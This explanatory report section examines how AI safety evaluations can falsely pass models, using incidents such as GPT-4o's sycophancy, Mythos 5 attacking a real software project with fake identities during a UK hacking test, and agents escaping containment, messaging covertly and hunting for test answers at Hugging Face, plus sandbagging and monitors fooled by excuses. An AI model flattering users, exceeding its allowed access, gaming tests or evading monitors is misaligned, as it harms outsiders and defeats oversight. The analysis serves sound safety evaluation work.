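- If two evaluators cannot share a test, have both of them test one additional model that is available to each. If its failure rate is 2 per cent with one evaluator and 10 per cent with the other, a similar gap on the model in question says little about that model.

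## Comparing passed evaluations with what happened later

A model's behavior after an evaluation can show whether a pass was correct. Often, though, nobody had tested for the problem that appeared, so there was no pass to contradict. Failures can also happen because testers didn't elicit an ability, the test was unlike real use, or somebody had evidence of the problem and went ahead anyway. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve missing tests and bad decisions.

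### The GPT-4o update that became sycophantic

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

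OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before launching a model update. Results on its standard question sets, including those about behaviour, were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new version. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update.

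OpenAI's tests did not cover sycophancy, so the update's release was not a case of a false pass. OpenAI then overruled the only people who had noticed something wrong. The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding the problem, because training had rewarded the new version partly for earning a thumbs-up from users, and OpenAI's A/B tests counted the same kind of rating. A model trained this way will probably do well on such a test even if its answers are bad for users.

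Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers. OpenAI now says it will block launches because of such doubts even when the metrics look good. That policy would have stopped this launch, but it could also block harmless updates that make testers uneasy, and one case isn't enough to tell how often that would happen.

### Attacks on outsiders during a British hacking test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code,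 and AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. However, agents took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the information they needed. The 9 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

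Anthropic audited Mythos 5's behaviour before releasing it in June. It described the audits in September, in an analysis of four other incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was given practice in accepting that some tasks cannot be done. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and its scores were comparable to those of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic released the version without the practice because employees found it much more usable.

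Anthropic acknowledges that its audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real. The decision to treat the lower score as noise also contributed to the failure. Anthropic now considers removing the practice tasks a mistake.

Whether the audit was a false pass depends on how broad its conclusion was. Anthropic later built a test for biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. On a scale where 10 is worst, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Mythos Preview about 2.4. If the audit's conclusion was that Mythos 5 behaved as well as Mythos Preview, it was wrong about at least this behaviour, but if it covered only the situations tested, it may still be correct.

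In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published AISI's own analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They simulated the moment before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. With about four of the additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. A test based on such questions would therefore have passed the model even though it continued the attack in the simulation.

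The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider. Anthropic had built its own simulation of such incidents and ran it 150 times.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | AISI: main reason given when it did not | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | 82% |
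| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope | not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope | not tested |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | not tested |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope | not tested |

Mythos 5 did worst in both tests among the models they share, but the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ widely between the tests. This is partly because Anthropic counted creating a fake identity as severe harm, while AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic's automated auditor also tried to provoke misbehaviour. Neither figure predicts how often these models would attack someone in ordinary use.

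The two zeros also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might not have stopped. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons for stopping, but Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

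### The Hugging Face incident

Also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of the ability to exploit software weaknesses. They escaped their isolated environment, exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and searched for the test's answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

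ExploitGym measures ability, so a result on it could not show whether a model would stay within the limits set for it. OpenAI did not create a test of the tendency to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym until after the incident, so there was no earlier pass for the incident to contradict.

OpenAI had warnings before the main break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the same activity, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, agents overloaded the shared service, and responders found that it had been seriously compromised. The people leading that response did not understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The main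 break-in began four days later, and OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity behind it until 19 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

The test encouraged the behaviour. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join in. To avoid a false pass on ability, evaluators use hard tasks, large budgets and few safeguards, and here those conditions made misbehaviour more likely. They need to contain such tests as if the model might also fail a propensity test.

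In preliminary experiments after the incident, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its finished products. This is a large reduction, but the remaining rate depends on the starting rate. A hundredfold drop would leave 1 run in 1,000 if the starting rate were 10 per cent, or 1 in 10,000 if it were 1 per cent. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, published a separate 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report.

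An evaluation meant to inform a release comes too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use. The research model had no planned release. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, it described pausing another model that had escaped its sealed environment before release. Developers therefore need some evidence about a model's behaviour before their own staff and testers give it powerful tools.

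Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. This is closer to a false pass than the GPT-4o case, because the review was about alignment. The review failed mainly because it was not realistic enough. It was too short to reproduce the long runs on networked computers that most concerned Anthropic.

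### Forecasts that held up

Tests have also predicted later events correctly. AISI had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step attacks on simulated networks. In its first statement on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) concluded that these abilities carry over to real systems. This supports AISI's finding of danger but provides little evidence that passes are reliable, because a test that is right whenever it finds an ability can still miss that ability in other models.

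The most direct evidence on prediction comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write its own answers. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those answers as a forecast, then compared it with the rate in real use after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, before it knew the outcome. It also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, for a total of 60 comparisons.

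The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to a summary of the research, *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The worst forecasts were wrong by a factor of about ten. To allow for errors that large, a developer with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would need a forecast of about 1 in 100,000 to pass a model.

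The researchers also compared this method with challenging prompts, the deliberately difficult requests that developers often use in safety tests. A post on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports the results for behaviours whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. A falling failure rate on challenging prompts is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour will become rarer in use, although such prompts can still reveal weaknesses that ordinary conversations would not.

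The evidence on the size of the rates is weaker. For behaviours that changed by at least that much, the simulation's estimates were more accurate than those from challenging prompts in 4 of 4 cases, and more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in 8 of 11. If the simulation and the previous rate were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well against the previous rate about 11 per cent of the time. For behaviours that changed less, the simulation did worse than the previous rate in 6 of 9 cases. This is unsurprising, since an old rate is a good forecast when little changes, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

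These results apply to behaviour common enough to count in ordinary conversations with OpenAI's models. The researchers describe agents' use of tools as the hardest case, because a realistic simulation must reproduce files, networks and outside services. The AISI, Anthropic and Hugging Face incidents all happened in that kind of setting. The method also forecasts rates only for behaviours someone has chosen to measure, so it would not have given a sycophancy rate for GPT-4o unless OpenAI had added that category. The researchers also searched for new kinds of misbehaviour and found one, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

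### Why nobody knows the false-pass rate

A false-pass rate can mean the share of dangerous models that pass or the share of passes that are false. The second depends on how many of the tested models are dangerous, even when the test stays the same. Suppose a test passes 10 per cent of dangerous models and all acceptable ones. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, one of the 91 passes is false, or about 1 per cent. If 50 are dangerous, 5 of the 55 passes are false, or about 9 per cent.

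Counting incidents gives neither figure, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. GPT-4o's flattery was visible to a huge number of users within days, but one of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. AISI has also been reviewing about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

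Even a thorough search for incidents depends on how well the monitor detects them. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of its Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. After Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, which claimed that the environment was simulated, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A model that gives plausible excuses while misbehaving is therefore less likely to be counted in incident totals.

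A missed ability may be even harder to notice. If evaluators wrongly conclude that a model can't help with a weapon, the mistake will be discovered only if someone later elicits the ability or investigators trace a real attack to the model. None of the incidents here revealed a dangerous ability that weak elicitation had missed, but that doesn't mean such false passes are rare.

If developers had published 200 passes and later events had contradicted three, at least 1.5 per cent of the passes would be false. If people noticed only one failure in ten, the true figure would be about 15 per cent. Nobody can count the actual passes properly, because developers rarely publish them with enough detail to check. OpenAI called GPT-4o's results generally good, and Anthropic called the difference between its two versions of Mythos 5 normal variation, but neither company gave the number of trials and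 failures with its statement.

Changes made after a test also make it harder to compare the result with what happened later. Developers add filters, rewrite a model's instructions or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They may also restrict who can use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If no harm follows, the pass may have been correct, the safeguards may have worked, or too few people may have had the chance to cause harm. Models that fail a test are also more likely to stay unreleased or restricted, so there is less evidence of what they would have done.

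### Data that would give a rate

To estimate how often dangerous models pass, evaluators need to test models they already know are dangerous, called positive controls. Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack is a small example. Eight production models never attacked Hugging Face in the simulation, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. This makes the production models' results more informative than they would be alone.

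Estimating how often dangerous models pass would require many models made dangerous in different ways, and evaluators who don't know which models those are. If 3 of 20 dangerous models passed, the estimated rate would be 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 36 per cent. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic said in its April 2026 risk update that its assessment would probably have detected Mythos Preview if the model had been coherently misaligned. The same method could test that claim.

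To estimate how many passes are false, developers would have to register every pass before release, including the exact claim, the model version, the safeguards, and the numbers of trials and failures. Independent reviewers would then examine a random sample of real use without knowing the test results. They would need to use the same sampling rate for models that had not passed, where a limited release of those models was safe enough. Developers would also have to record each change to the safeguards and keep the tested version available for repeat tests.

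Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take a sample of about 30,000 independent tasks without a failure, and more if reviewers miss some failures. OpenAI's study drew on about 1.3 million conversations, so a developer could collect a large enough sample for common misbehaviour in chat. For harms too rare to appear in samples of that size, evaluators would have to rely on tests of models known to be dangerous.

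## Deciding on a release with a passed evaluation

A developer whose model has passed can release it, release it with extra protections, or hold it back. How strong the pass needs to be depends on how likely it seemed before testing that the model was dangerous, and on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay an acceptable one.

### How much evidence a release needs

Let the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable model be one unit, and let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model in the same units. The expected cost of release is the probability of danger times L. The expected cost of delay is the probability that the model is acceptable times one. Release is therefore the cheaper choice when the odds of danger are no higher than 1/L. The odds after a test are the prior odds, meaning the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result,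 so a pass justifies release if its likelihood ratio is no higher than:

required likelihood ratio = 1 / (L × prior odds)

Kaur applies this rule to a regulator who considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and who starts from even odds that the model is dangerous. For a pass to justify release, a dangerous model must be at most a hundredth as likely to pass as an acceptable one. After a pass at that ratio, the probability that the model is dangerous is about 1 per cent.

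The table gives the required ratio for other starting points and the number of clean trials needed to reach it. These figures hold if the trials are independent, a dangerous model does the dangerous thing in 1 per cent of them, and an acceptable model does it in 0.5 per cent.

| Probability of danger before the test | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 (915 trials) | 0.001 (1,372 trials) |
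| 10% | 0.09 (478 trials) | 0.009 (936 trials) |
| 1% | 0.99 (2 trials) | 0.099 (460 trials) |

Someone who starts with a prior of 1 per cent and a cost ratio of 100 hardly needs a test. A developer could therefore justify almost any release by choosing a low enough prior after seeing the results. Kaur recommends publishing the prior odds and the cost ratio along with the threshold they produce. The developer should also set them before testing and give reasons, such as how close the previous version came to the threshold and how much the new one has improved on related tasks.

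People who accept the same test results can still disagree about whether to release a model. Most of the losses from a delay fall on the developer, while much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on others, so a developer will probably give that harm less weight relative to delay than the public would.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) prefer to state the risk threshold in words rather than numbers. They argue that nobody can yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds reliably, and that tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than exists. This is a good reason not to treat a required ratio of 0.01 as precise. The rule is still useful for planning, because it can show in advance that even a pass on a proposed test would not be strong enough evidence.

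In the table, making a wrong release ten times as harmful adds only about 458 trials to the number required, whatever the prior. This small increase depends on every trial adding new evidence.

### Why more trials stop helping

Sometimes a single cause lets a dangerous model pass every trial. The model may recognise the whole suite as a test and hold back throughout, one missing tool may stop it in every run, or the grader may overlook the form in which it gives dangerous answers. Let m be the probability that such a shared cause is present. If it is absent, a dangerous model reveals the danger in each trial with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n trials is then:

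P(pass | dangerous) = m + (1 − m)(1 − q)^n

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. In this example, q is 1 per cent, the prior odds are even, and an acceptable model is certain to pass.

| Probability of a shared cause (m) | Probability of danger after passing 520 trials | After passing 5,200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
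| 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% |

As the number of trials grows, the second term of the formula approaches zero and the likelihood ratio approaches m. A regulator who requires a ratio of 0.01 therefore needs to know that m is below 0.01, and no number of further trials on the same model can establish that.

In principle, positive controls can measure m, the chance that the test misses a dangerous model. But by the zero-failure bound, the test would have to catch all of 299 different dangerous models to show that m is below 1 per cent. The auditing game run by AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI had only two sandbagging models. For now, m is a matter of judgment, and it is hard to justify an estimate below 1 per cent for a behaviour that a model could hide.

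Kaur uses information theory to reach a similar limit. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, testers observe the model only through that strategy, which limits how much all the tests together can reveal. Adding up the evidence from each test separately would therefore overstate the total.

Adding a different kind of test can help more than running extra trials of the same one. Suppose a developer uses two tests of 520 trials each, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of a shared cause. A model that passes both then has a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 9.1 per cent if it passes 5,200 trials of one test. The benefit disappears if the model recognises both as tests. OpenAI also concludes that fixed tests, observation of real use and audits by adversarial AI agents provide more convincing evidence together than any one of them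 alone.

### The chain of claims in an inability case

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In such industries, a safety case covers a system from the start of development to decommissioning. AI developers have mostly relied on the simplest kind, an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

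Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at AISI, wrote a template of this kind for hacking. It breaks the general claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk into smaller claims that tests and experts can support. One branch of the argument works like this:

| Link | Claim | Support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The easiest routes to serious harm include a non-expert attacking critical infrastructure | Risk research, checked by outside experts or government | Some methods of attack are secret |
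| Required ability | To succeed, the non-expert would need enough help to perform like a trained beginner in cybersecurity | Expert judgment | A model could cause harm through more attacks instead of better ones |
| Proxy task | Exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws measure that help | Experts, and tests of people who have only a search engine | The developer may choose tasks that the model does badly |
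| Failure on the proxy task | The model scores below the beginner's level | Test results, reviewed transcripts, further training | Weak elicitation or sandbagging |
| Margin | The threshold is low enough to allow for better tools and data later | A conservative threshold | Attackers' methods improve by more than the margin |

The template starts with the easiest attacks because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It also lists each known reason a claim might be false, which safety engineers call a defeater. The tests don't cover kinds of attack that nobody has seen before, so the developer has to monitor use after release and be ready to take the model offline. Taking it offline is impossible once other people have copied its weights.

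Some claims in the template have no evidence behind them. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume that they have listed every important source of weak elicitation. They suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying the uncertainty through to the conclusion. If five claims each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and any one error could let a dangerous model pass, the chance of at least one error would be 9.6 per cent, which is close to the highest value of m in the illustration.

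The margin is especially hard to set. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5 per cent of the flaws of one common type in a 2024 benchmark. With a better scaffold from Google, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts, a larger increase than any plausible margin would have covered. Better scaffolds have usually added much less to recent models, often under 10 points, so the margin can be smaller if the developer has already tried several strong scaffolds and large token budgets.

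The template is also out of date on sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. GPT-6 Astra has since underperformed without being detected when OpenAI told it to, so a new safety case would need much stronger evidence about sandbagging.

### Assumptions a developer should declare

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should publish the assumptions behind a safety claim, justify each one, and let outside experts review the justifications. They list three assumptions for a model that already exists:

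- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that cannot do the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one either.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

The second condition is stricter than it looks, because the proxy is valid only if a model that fails it has no other way to cause the same harm. For example, a model that fails every exercise in breaking into a server might still get in by persuading an employee to hand over a password.

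Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, because evaluators only have to find what human attackers could find. Evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers by using a helpful-only version of the model or by training it further. But if the safety case relies on that advantage, it also relies on nobody stealing the weights, so it has to cover the developer's security. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities or methods that no evaluator thought of.

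Applying a pass to future models requires seven more assumptions. The evaluators must have foreseen new routes to harm. Milder warning abilities must appear before the dangerous ones, and the tests must measure them properly and elicit them fully. The gap between the two must be long enough for a test to fall within it. For example, a developer that tests every four months may never see the warning if models progress from the milder abilities to the dangerous ones in three. The developer must also track everything that makes models more capable, and its forecasts must be accurate.

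When a developer cannot justify the assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart say it should still run the tests but not cite them as evidence of safety. They also say regulators should then halt development. This standard is demanding, and they accept that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions. Stating the assumptions is easier than justifying them, and is useful even without a justification. For example, a developer that passes a hacking test might state that it assumes attackers will spend no more than $10,000 on a target, explain why, and give the token price at which it would repeat the test.

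### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic understanding of its own circumstances, called situational awareness. It tested the model for both abilities and concluded that the model did not have what it would need.

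*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its logic, worked out for themselves how harm could occur, judged how strongly each piece of evidence supported its claim, and wrote counter-cases arguing that the conclusion did not follow.

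The reviewers could not tell exactly what the case covered. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from one incident. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it only as research.

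The reviewers then looked for severe harm that had happened without great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold. CrowdStrike is the better example because it shows that one change by someone with privileged access can do enormous damage before ordinary checks stop it. A model with similar access might not need exceptional stealth to cause such damage.

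The evidence was also narrower than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would realise that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They found that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. In one of the latter, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time. DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging could undermine the results but did nothing to rule it out.

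The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They did not publish likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

The review is limited because the reviewers set out to break the argument and had little contact with DeepMind. Some of the analysis they found missing may exist unpublished. They also held the case to the standard for a release decision, which DeepMind may not have intended. They point out that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the zero-failure bound, showing this through testing would take about three billion trials without a failure, so no case based only on evaluations could meet that requirement. The reviewers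 still considered DeepMind's case unusually clear and open for a public justification of a model release, and that openness made their review possible.

### Checking the process as well as the product

One of the counter-cases argues that tests of the product can never be enough to justify releasing a system that could cause severe harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about the organisation that builds and runs the system. The reviewers describe four ways in which a developer with good test results could still go wrong:

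- It updates the model after testing without checking whether the results still hold.
- The testing software has a flaw, or the model has tampered with it.
- Commercial pressure overrides safety concerns because nobody has the authority to stop a release.
- Staff lack the training to interpret the results, or are afraid to report problems.

OpenAI's record supports the argument, since its staff followed up on an alert before the main break-in at Hugging Face but let the test continue. No score for the model could have revealed that weakness in the staff's response. A developer could test its staff by planting a realistic alert, then recording how long the alert takes to reach someone who can stop a run and what that person decides. Evidence about the process makes it more likely that somebody will notice and act on a false pass, though it does not make a weak evaluation stronger.

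### When tests can no longer rule out danger

As models improve, tests more often leave it unclear whether a model has a dangerous ability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with better protection against theft of its weights. Anthropic applied these measures because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them, although it had been able to do so for every earlier model. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

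OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By December 2025, OpenAI was also planning as though new models could pose a high risk in hacking.

These decisions reversed the usual burden of proof. Under the older approach, a developer added safeguards once tests had found a danger, whereas under the precautionary approach it adds them unless tests have convincingly ruled the danger out. An inconclusive result now leads to more safeguards, so the developer no longer benefits from a vague test.

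The decision rule shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has passed but still has a 9.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. Suppose also that safeguards would prevent 95 per cent of the harm from a wrong release, and that their drawbacks, mostly needless refusals, would be a fifth as bad as a delay.

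| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release without extra safeguards | 9.5% × 100 = 9.5 |
| Release with safeguards | 9.5% × 5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Delay | 90.5% × 1 = 0.9 |

Releasing with safeguards is the best choice by a small margin. If the safeguards prevented 90 per cent of the harm instead of 95, the cost would rise to about 1.2 and waiting would be the better choice. The decision to release therefore depends on the safeguard evaluation, where a pass can also be false. If the only safeguards are filters on what users can ask, they do little about a model that might misbehave on its own.

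### Release procedures in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several features that developers' policies share, including a commitment to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the protections are ready. The decisions rest mostly with the developers' own leaders and boards. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 overview, reports that Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, and that internal councils review Google DeepMind's response plans.

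OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model with a High capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical capability, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer can no longer argue that such a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, so the case for release has to rest on safeguards and the model's behaviour.

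eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers the original version of its framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adapts the company's practices to Californian and European law. It mainly covers models in external use, but also some internal models that might circumvent oversight.

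OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a three-stage procedure. In the research stage, models run in sealed environments with no live internet access. OpenAI's employees then use them for practical work, and finally they go to outside customers. A model needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI also introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

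Staged reviews suit the evidence better than a single decision before release, because an early pass only has to justify a small increase in access, where a mistake does less harm. Monitored use at each stage then provides a different kind of evidence for the next decision. Staged reviews also cover models with no planned release, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. One weakness is that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear who makes them when it does not.

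### The missing step from results to safety

Critics often say that developers publish test results and a conclusion without the argument that connects them. Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability arguments, often without stating them explicitly. DeepMind did state its argument, but its reviewers found no explanation of why the remaining risks were acceptable. Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether different test results would have changed the decision to release.

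DeepMind answered in the safety case itself that the defeaters it had listed were important, but that it expected the argument to hold for the near future. OpenAI's more general answer, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. But it calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

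That is a fair account of why the arguments are weak, but it doesn't explain why a weak argument is enough for a release. A developer could explain this without solving the scientific problem. It could publish the prior odds it used, how it weighed the harm of a wrong release against that of a wrong delay, its estimate of the chance that a shared cause made the tests misleading, and the result that would have led it to delay the release.

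OpenAI has also invited outsiders to examine parts of its reasoning. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations to work inside the company as embedded assessors, complementing its safety cases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the four claims that Apollo Research will assess over four months:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
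- Even determined testers cannot provoke the models into subversion.
- No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

This structure is better than a list of scores because its claims draw on training records, tests and real use, which are less likely to all mislead for the same reason. But the claims are not fully independent. If the fourth claim is false, seeing no subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence.

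Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says the assessors' access is very narrow. She says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

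## Reporting a pass when the evaluator cannot block a release

The assessors working inside OpenAI see what OpenAI agrees to show them, and British and American government testers work on similar terms. Before release, developers voluntarily give models to the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISSI (until recently called CAISI). Both institutions send their findings to the developer, who decides how to respond.

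### What the two institutes offer

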